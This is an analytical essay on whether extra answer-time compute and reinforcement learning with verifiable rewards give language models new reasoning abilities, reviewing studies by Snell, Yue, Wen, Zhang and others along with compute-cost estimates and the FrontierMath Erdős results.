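In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how far extra compute at answer time can substitute for a larger language model. They gave extra compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it on 500 competition mathematics problems with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model could use the extra compute to revise its answer repeatedly or to search with a learned verifier that scored each step.

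Their comparison includes training. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and answering takes about 2. If the small model has N parameters, its total compute is 6N·D₁ + 2N·D₂, where D₁ is the number of pretraining tokens and D₂ is the number of tokens it will write in use. A model M times larger costs M times as much on both counts. To spend the same total, the small model can multiply its compute per answer by

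M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = D₂/D₁.

With M = 14, a lightly used model (R = 0.16) can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. The factor falls to about 63 at R = 0.79 and about 16 at R = 22, because heavier use spreads the compute saved in training over more answers.

Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by the small model's success rate over 2,048 attempts, so a "hard" problem was one it rarely or never solved. With light use, the small model generally beat the larger one on easy and intermediate problems. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and the larger model usually won. Heavy use also favoured the larger model, except on easy problems. They concluded that training compute and thinking compute are not exchangeable one for one. This is close to what the capability reading predicts, since extra thinking helped mainly on problems the small model could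 already solve some of the time.

The experiment favored the small model in some ways. The small model was specially trained to revise its answers, because prompting alone did not produce useful revisions, while the larger model was given no extra thinking at all. The comparison also left out the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to estimate difficulty. Even after this training, the small model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising, so the experimenters had to use a vote or a verifier to choose among the revisions. On the other hand, revision and verifier-guided search were early methods, so the failure on hard problems could be partly due to the methods rather than the model.

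To benefit from longer thinking, a weak model also needs a verifier suited to it. Snell and colleagues first trained a verifier on data based on GPT-4's solutions, and found that PaLM 2 could easily get high scores from it for wrong answers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a verifier trained on one model's solutions often misjudges another's, which likely explains PaLM 2's high scores. The arithmetic above leaves out the compute needed to train the verifier.

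### The reasoning floor

Training, as well as size, can make a model stronger. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether general-purpose models could match models trained to reason. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o-mini and four open Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The reasoning models were QwQ-32B-Preview and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning traces. Some experiments also included R1 itself. The tasks were MATH-500, the 2024 AIME, GPQA Diamond and a set of programming problems.

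For the vote, each general-purpose model made 256 attempts per question and each reasoning model made 100. The researchers also tried more elaborate methods, such as having a model revise its answers or score its own candidates. The 2026 ICML conference version of the paper, *Think Deep, Think Fast*, reports that general-purpose models did not match the accuracy of reasoning models "even with an order of magnitude more inference compute".

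The most informative comparison is between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1. They are the same size, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of compute. Voting and search improved the general-purpose Llama, but it still struggled to beat the distilled one. It was competitive only at token budgets too small for a long reasoning trace.

Wang and colleagues call this plateau the "reasoning floor". When they cut the reasoning models' traces short, accuracy eventually fell to the same level, so their advantage appeared only with longer traces. This result fits either reading, and Wu's objection to cutting models off before they have finished also applies here.

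The paper's claim that general-purpose models cannot escape the plateau "no matter how much inference compute is spent" is too strong. Voting always plateaus, because the winner eventually settles on the model's most common answer. The other selection methods used the same model as the judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trained verifiers might let general-purpose models close more of the gap.

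An outside checker can make a large difference. With one, a weaker model's repeated attempts beat the best single-attempt system in Brown and colleagues' experiment on software bugs. The reasoning floor is good evidence that general-purpose models can't reliably pick out their own correct answers, but much weaker evidence that they never produce them.

### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining compute

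Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of an improvement. A gain of 2 means reaching the same performance with half the compute (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). In Josephson's tests on a small model, three standard improvements to design and software gave a combined gain of about 3.5. The transformer itself gave a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale.

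In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the gain from reasoning training in terms of pretraining compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of earlier OpenAI models against their pretraining compute. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would be needed to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the amount used for the model without reasoning training. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

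Epoch's estimates of the gain ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. But Epoch had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, and it had few data points for its curves. The gain also varies by task. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined, and they showed little sign of improvement on one that involves guessing where someone took a photograph.

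Compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute used to generate longer answers, so a tenfold gain can look more efficient than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Suppose that a reasoning model writes 30 times as many tokens as its base model and scores as well as a model ten times larger. Under Snell and colleagues' accounting, the reasoning model uses less total compute than the larger model only while R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, is below about 1.35, counting inference tokens at the base model's shorter answer length. Above that, the larger model would reach the same score with less compute, provided that someone could train it.

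### Dividing the gain

Epoch also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Epoch compared both modes with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it assumed to be the base model. Training and thinking contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain were split evenly, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

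The philosopher Toby Ord argued that this division overstates the effect of training, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with thinking off. He drew a trend line through the newer model's scores at different lengths and estimated its score if it used only as many tokens as the older one. He attributed the difference between the two models at that length to training, and the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

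| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord is right to correct for length, which makes his comparison better than one that only switches thinking off. But he compares only one pair of models, and how they are related is an assumption. If the newer Claude also had improvements unrelated to reasoning, however, reasoning training would contribute even less at equal length than the comparison suggests.

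The larger problem is that the result depends on which change is counted first. Ord changes the model first, at the short length, and then lets the new model think for longer. Changing the length first would mean giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet thirty times as many tokens. These data don't show how much it would gain, but older models have usually gained little. GPT-4o's score on AIME rose by only about 4 points with a vote among 64 attempts. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained 4 points on Mock AIME, this order would credit 4 of the 49 points to longer thinking and 45 to training, the exact reverse of Ord's result.

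Ord's division is therefore useful for understanding cost, since most of the improvement requires long answers, which someone has to pay for with every use. It doesn't show that the older model could have improved as much by thinking longer. Ord himself holds that reinforcement learning teaches models to use longer traces productively, which is a change in the model.

He also estimated how the returns from scaling the two kinds of compute compare. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) retraces his argument from the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because accuracy rose roughly half as fast with training compute, that compute would have to grow a hundredfold twice, or 10,000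 times in total, to match the effect of 100 times more thinking.

Epoch replies that this conclusion relies too heavily on a few points from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. In another study, one reinforcement-learning method improved accuracy at more than twice the rate of another, so the slope for o1 may be a poor guide to later models. Epoch still agrees that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. It adds that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some tasks that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of test-time compute. Nobody can test "any amount", but if the claim holds at every practical budget, it is strong evidence against the view that reasoning is simply a matter of compute budget.

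Higher spending per task doesn't always mean longer thinking either. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models now complete larger tasks. A model that writes a whole program will use more tokens than one that corrects a single function, even if it thinks no longer about each line.

### Open problems at a fixed price

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reports a test on 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. This automatic check removes the problem of picking out the right answer, which made the reasoning floor hard to interpret.

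Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more impressive given the difference in price. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much, so the same $300 bought about half as many. The experimenters didn't know Astra's price when they ran the test and metered it at the older model's rate, so its failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true price, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

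Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. It resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
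| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Spending more helped, since every solution to the last three conjectures cost more than $300. But Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and resolved none of them. Overall, 14 of its 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, which would have been practically impossible if every conjecture had offered the same 7% chance. It could solve some conjectures almost every time, while most were far too hard for it at these budgets. A few attempts per conjecture can't show whether the rest are impossible for Astra or just very expensive.

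The "two against none" comparison between models is also less conclusive than it seems. Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, while the other four models tried each conjecture once and failed all eight attempts. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, eight failures would happen only once in 256 times, so these models were clearly weaker as a group at this budget. But each model failed only twice, and a model with a 30% chance on each conjecture would fail both about half the time. Only Astra received the larger budgets, so nobody knows how the others would perform with them.

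The difference is still surprising given how close the models are overall. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Other reports suggest that weaker models can reach some of the same results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten other open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a similar claim that Fable and OpenAI's Sol had both since proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. These claims are second-hand, and one comes from an employee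 of a competitor. People also chose the problems after learning that an AI system could solve them, so they didn't have to search for solvable ones. If the claims are right, though, part of Astra's apparent lead came from which problems people had thought to try.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch lists no costs for those proofs, so the faster progress could reflect a better model, a larger budget or both.

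### Whether expensive thinking becomes cheap

A later model may need much less thinking to reach a score that requires long and costly thinking today. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with only about 5 million tokens, as Epoch AI reports in its reply to Ord. The cost fell by a factor of about three because the newer model used less than an eighth as many tokens, though each token must have been nearly three times as expensive.

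Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by very roughly five to ten times per year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would then cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives an earlier figure, which is that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. This is weaker evidence about the cost of a task, because the price per token leaves out how many tokens a reasoning model writes.

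Better hardware and software account for part of the decline. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Through distillation, a small model can learn from reasoning traces that a large one used a lot of compute to produce. Snell and colleagues expected a similar loop within a single model, which would think at length about a problem and then train on the results, making the gains from longer thinking part of its trained ability.

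A weak model can use this loop to improve without a stronger teacher, but it can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves and that something can check. For other problems, the good traces have to come from a stronger model, which someone has to build first.

Epoch also expects limits to the trend. Models below some size may be unable to do general work on long tasks, however good the model they were distilled from. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may be falling faster than the price of getting the same quality of work outside benchmarks.

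## Does reinforcement learning teach reasoning or draw out what was there?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts, so training can make a correct solution more likely only after the model has written one. RLVR might therefore add no new reasoning and only raise the frequency of solutions the base model already wrote occasionally. If so, anyone with a reliable checker could get the same solutions by sampling the base model many times, and the benefit of training would be to save compute.

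### What base models solve with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. (For programming and images, the starting models had already had some further training after pretraining.)

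Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The same pattern appeared within a single training run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table shows its scores at different points in the run, both on those problems and on 821 others from the same set.

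| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, one-attempt accuracy on the new problems rose by only 3 points, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by more than 4. But the fall is less general than the paper's summary implies. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, and three of the resulting models solved as many of the new problems within 256 attempts as the base model did, or slightly more. With all six algorithms, one-attempt accuracy more than doubled, while the share solved within 256 attempts hardly changed.

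The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models missed. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model missed only one of those.

As further evidence, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own more typical responses. They infer that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. But averaging over tokens can hide a rare step. If a 2,000-token solution depends on one step that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, that step raises the solution's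 perplexity by less than 1%.

Distillation, by contrast, produced a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, that scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k can reveal when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, so the RLVR result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the measure. The difference also fits how the two methods work, since distillation supplies solutions from outside the model and RLVR doesn't.

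### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random among these 1,000 numbers would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.999^256), and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts.

A base model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the more its answers vary, the more chances it has to do so. When Zhang and colleagues drew 16 responses per AIME problem, their base model gave 9.4 different answers on average and its RL-trained version gave 8.0. Luck therefore probably helps base models more than trained ones when many responses are drawn per problem.

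Lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests. When they removed the 2024 AIME problems that a base model could occasionally answer without writing any steps, the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 problems kept their shape. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case.

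What counts as valid is open to dispute, though. One of the two traces that the paper prints as correct reasoning by the base model concerns a town of 900 residents who own various combinations of four items. The model used the right formula, but it added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then added 437 and twice 234 and got 805 instead of 905. The trace shows that the model could find a method for solving the problem, but also that it got the right answer, 73, only because the two errors of 100 happened to cancel out.

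Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k. An attempt counts only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If D of n attempts meet this standard, the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n−D, k)/C(n, k),

which is the usual formula for pass@k with D in place of the number of right answers.

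The researchers used CoT-pass@k to compare Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version. There were too many reasoning traces for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each one several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which the base model couldn't have memorised because it was released after the model's training data ended. The two models differed less on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

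Errors by the judge could bias the result in either direction. At large k, one wrongly accepted trace is enough to count a problem as solved, which should have helped the base model catch up, but it didn't. However, the judge had to find the reasoning complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected sound solutions that skipped steps. The test covered only one pair of models and only mathematics, so the result is good evidence that pass@k overstates base models' ability on hard exams, but it does not refute the programming results.

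Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. In GRPO, the training algorithm DeepSeek used, a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's "advantage" is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

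Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning gives it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.18. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of about +1.9 and flawed ones about −0.2, so training favours sound reasoning even though nothing checks the reasoning itself. But half of the right answers in this example come from flawed reasoning, and training reinforces each of them as strongly as a right answer from sound reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the model ended up answering nearly all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

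The argument also assumes that the model sometimes reasons soundly, since otherwise training would have no sound attempts to reinforce. Wen and colleagues' theory is therefore closer to Yue and colleagues' position than the dispute suggests, because both describe training that makes the model do more often something it could already do.

### Problems that no attempt solves

If every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The reward then teaches the model nothing about that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

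1 − (1−p)^8 − p^8.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) compares several sampled answers to the same problem, so it provides a training signal only when some are right and others wrong. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, the chance that eight samples include both is 99% when p is one half, 8% when p is 1%, and 0.08% when p is 0.01%. Ordinary RLVR therefore provides almost no training signal on the problems a model almost never solves, which are the ones it would have to learn to solve for its range to grow.

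Longer and more varied training might still expand what a model can solve. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can do this. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had kept to a single subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models could really explore. The team observed new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k, so *ProRL* is mixed evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model, and the decline they found over 450 steps came from a model trained on only 2,000 problems.

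Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the all-failed groups. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which it could barely solve and which it couldn't. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the first model's limit, and they trained the first model on those solutions. Next, they used GRPO to train it on problems chosen to be hard but sometimes solvable. They ran this cycle three times, remeasuring the model's limit each time.

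Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised average pass@256 on two AIME exams and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

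This suggests that training can extend a model's range, but the teacher's solutions added outside material, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone. There were few of these solutions, and Cai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning accounts for the rest of the improvement. But they compare only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so their results can't show how much the teacher's solutions would have achieved without reinforcement learning.

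The measurements also have problems. Qwen3-8B starts at 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, although Zhang and colleagues measured about 76% for the base version of that model. The distilled model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge mathematical reasoning starts at 15.2%. If a tight output limit or a formatting fault caused such low scores, part of the gain would come from learning to answer within the limit or in the right format. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the separate count is 86.

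Even when the counts are accurate, a model may be able to solve a problem recorded as unsolved. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. When a problem moves from unsolved to solved, the model's chance of solving it may only have risen from very low to low.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

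Zhang and colleagues changed what a base model writes and measured how much of the gain from RL each change recovered. They used the small base model and the RL-trained version described in the opening section, with 16 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

Power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, is a method for getting better reasoning from a base model without training. It raises the probability of every complete response to a power, in this case 4, and rescales the results. If one response was twice as probable as another, it becomes sixteen times as probable. No one can list all possible responses, so the software repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule based on the probabilities. If reinforcement learning only makes a model favor the responses that were already most probable, power sampling should give a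 similar gain.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the RL model scored 84.4%. On the AIME exams from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with or without power sampling. On the 2025 exam, power sampling did better than ordinary sampling (13.8% against 9.6%), but always picking the most probable next token did about as well. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses that ended without an answer from 12% to 22%.

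This is evidence against a simple version of the view that RL sharpens the base model, but hardly against Yue and colleagues' version. They hold that RLVR makes correct responses more probable. Power sampling instead favors responses that are already probable, and on a hard problem the most probable responses are usually wrong. The sampler also ran for a limited number of steps, so it may not have reached its target distribution.

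Next, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the base model's tokens with the RL model's. At each step, they compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If the tokens differed, they inserted the RL model's token, and both models continued from there. The table compares this hybrid with several simpler changes.

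| Method | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.74% |
| Hybrid, with the RL model's token wherever the two models differ | 18.44% |
| RL model | 19.32% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% |

The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%), although the RL model supplied only about 4% of its tokens. Recovery was similar for two other pairs of models on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues refer to "a few decisions", but 4% of a long response is about 250 tokens, and each one changes the text the base model continues from.

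The opening word alone recovered about a third of the gain. The RL model always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its score from 10.00% to 13.23%. In 43% of these responses, "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", a stray piece of chat formatting, so some of the improvement may come from removing that word. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because beginning with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61% and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

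The RL model's later choices added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues examined the hybrid's successful responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% introduced words such as "Alright" or "Wait". But an occasional "Wait" was useful. In one response, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and the RL model's "Wait" then led to a check for double-counting.

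Inserting "Wait" by rule lowered accuracy. One rule inserted it whenever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another inserted it after an "Alright" opening, and accuracy fell to 0.26%. The RL model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response on its own, so the word helps only in the right place.

Finding where to insert tokens was easier than choosing good ones. The base model's own uncertainty predicted very well where its next-token probabilities would differ most from the RL model's. But when the software inserted the base model's own top token at those points, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points over the "Alright" opening.

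### Better choices or longer responses?

Training had doubled the model's average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, and the hybrid's responses were almost as long, at 6,217 tokens. All three had the same token limit, so the base model could have written more. The experiment didn't test the base model writing equally long responses without the RL model's help, so it can't separate the benefit of better choices from the benefit of doing more work. An unknown part of the gain could therefore come from extra compute, which would support the view of reasoning as a compute budget.

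A separate run with many more attempts allows a comparison at roughly equal token counts. The table gives the percentage of the 120 problems solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

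When both models get the same number of attempts, the base model catches up with the RL model only at 256. But the base model's responses are half as long. At the average lengths above, 128 attempts by the base model use about as many tokens as 64 by the RL model, roughly 416,000 per problem. With that budget, the base model solves 52.5% of problems and the RL model 51.9%. With twice that budget, the base model leads by more than 4 percentage points. The base model therefore catches up sooner when the two are compared by tokens than on the usual pass@k curves, which compare them by attempts, although lucky answers may account for some of this.

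The same correction applies to the hybrid's lead. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, about 6 points more than either model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the RL model's choices are worth more than its own coverage suggests. That seems right when the hybrid is compared with the RL model, whose responses are about as long. But its lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. That lead also disappears at equal numbers of tokens, where the hybrid solved 61.0% with 128 attempts and the base model solved 61.6% with 256. The hybrid also has to run both models at every step, so each of its tokens takes more compute.

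All these comparisons assume a checker that recognises a right answer. Given a checker, four attempts by the base model solve slightly more problems than a single attempt by the RL model, using about twice the tokens. The base model does much worse when no checker is available. A vote among 16 of its responses was right on 16.7% of the problems, while the RL model's single attempts averaged 19.3% with an eighth of the tokens. The same difficulty in recognising right answers produces the reasoning floor in general-purpose models.

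### Verification, backtracking and knowing when to use them

If RLVR strengthens what a base model already does, the outcome should depend on the model's habits before training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines four such habits: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the goal). It concludes that a model's initial tendency towards these behaviours plays a crucial role in whether it improves through reinforcement learning, and calls their presence a causal factor.

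The experiments used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Backtracking and verification mattered most, as one would expect when a player can try a combination, see at once that it misses the target and try another. Other behaviours may matter in programming or creative writing, according to the paper.

The finding offers some support for both views. A larger compute budget helps little without these habits, which fits the view of reasoning as a capability. But the habits come before the reinforcement learning, which then helps a model use extra compute effectively. That fits the idea that RLVR makes existing abilities more useful.

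*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The researchers first identified recurring types of reasoning step in the internal activity of reasoning models. They then had the base model write the text, using signals from the reasoning model to decide which type of step should come next and vectors from the base model to induce it. If the combination performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to perform the steps, and training mainly taught it when to use them.

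This recovered strikingly different amounts of performance in RL-trained and distilled models, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of training teach "fundamentally different things". Yue and colleagues reached a consistent result with a quite different method, finding that distillation widened a model's range and RLVR didn't.

Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea that RL teaches timing, since "Wait" helped where the RL model wrote it and hurt where a rule inserted it. But the results don't test this idea directly. A direct test would keep only the RL model's reflective words, where the model wrote them, and compare this with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. Most of the replacements were ordinary wording, which suggests that timing a few well-known habits is only part of what the RL model contributed.

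### When reliability becomes a new ability

If a student solves a type of equation in one attempt out of ten before a course and every time after it, she has learned something, even if every step was already familiar. Psychologists would describe this as a change in performance more than in competence. In ordinary speech, we would say she can now do it, because being able to do something normally includes doing it when asked.

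By that standard, RLVR does give models new abilities. On 120 AIME problems, it nearly doubled the chance of a right answer on the first attempt, and a vote among many attempts by the base model couldn't match that accuracy. Choosing the next step is also a skill in itself. The base model could write almost all of the text of a successful solution, but on its own it rarely made the choices that led to one.

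The evidence is weak that RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't solve at any practical budget. Base models catch up in programming, where luck plays little part. The clearest reported case of a model gaining this ability relied on a teacher's solutions, and its starting scores are doubtful. The best evidence for the claim is Wen and colleagues' results on AIME, but these depend on how a small model graded the soundness of the reasoning.

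Greater reliability could still produce such abilities on longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and nothing checks them along the way. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will complete the task in 36% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

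If RLVR improved AIME solutions mainly in this way, the trained models should have kept a large lead at 256 attempts, but they didn't. AIME problems may be too short for the effect to show. The effect could still explain Epoch AI's observation that more reinforcement learning has let models complete some tasks that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of thinking. Comparing a base model with its RLVR-trained version on much longer problems, with many attempts and a reliable checker, would test this explanation.

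## Why do intermediate steps help, and does their content matter?

A reasoning trace gives a model extra passes through the network and records results for later passes to use, and either could explain why it helps. If the benefit comes mostly from the extra passes, a row of dots should help almost as much as a worked solution. Corrupting the recorded results should make the answer wrong if the model relies mostly on those. Each prediction holds for some problems, and the theory of what transformers can compute largely explains which ones.

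### A ball under five cups

A ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 4. The task is to say where the ball ends up.

A model that writes a trace can record the ball's position after each swap: 4, 4, 3, 1, 5, 5. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so each pass needs only a small computation, however many swaps there are.

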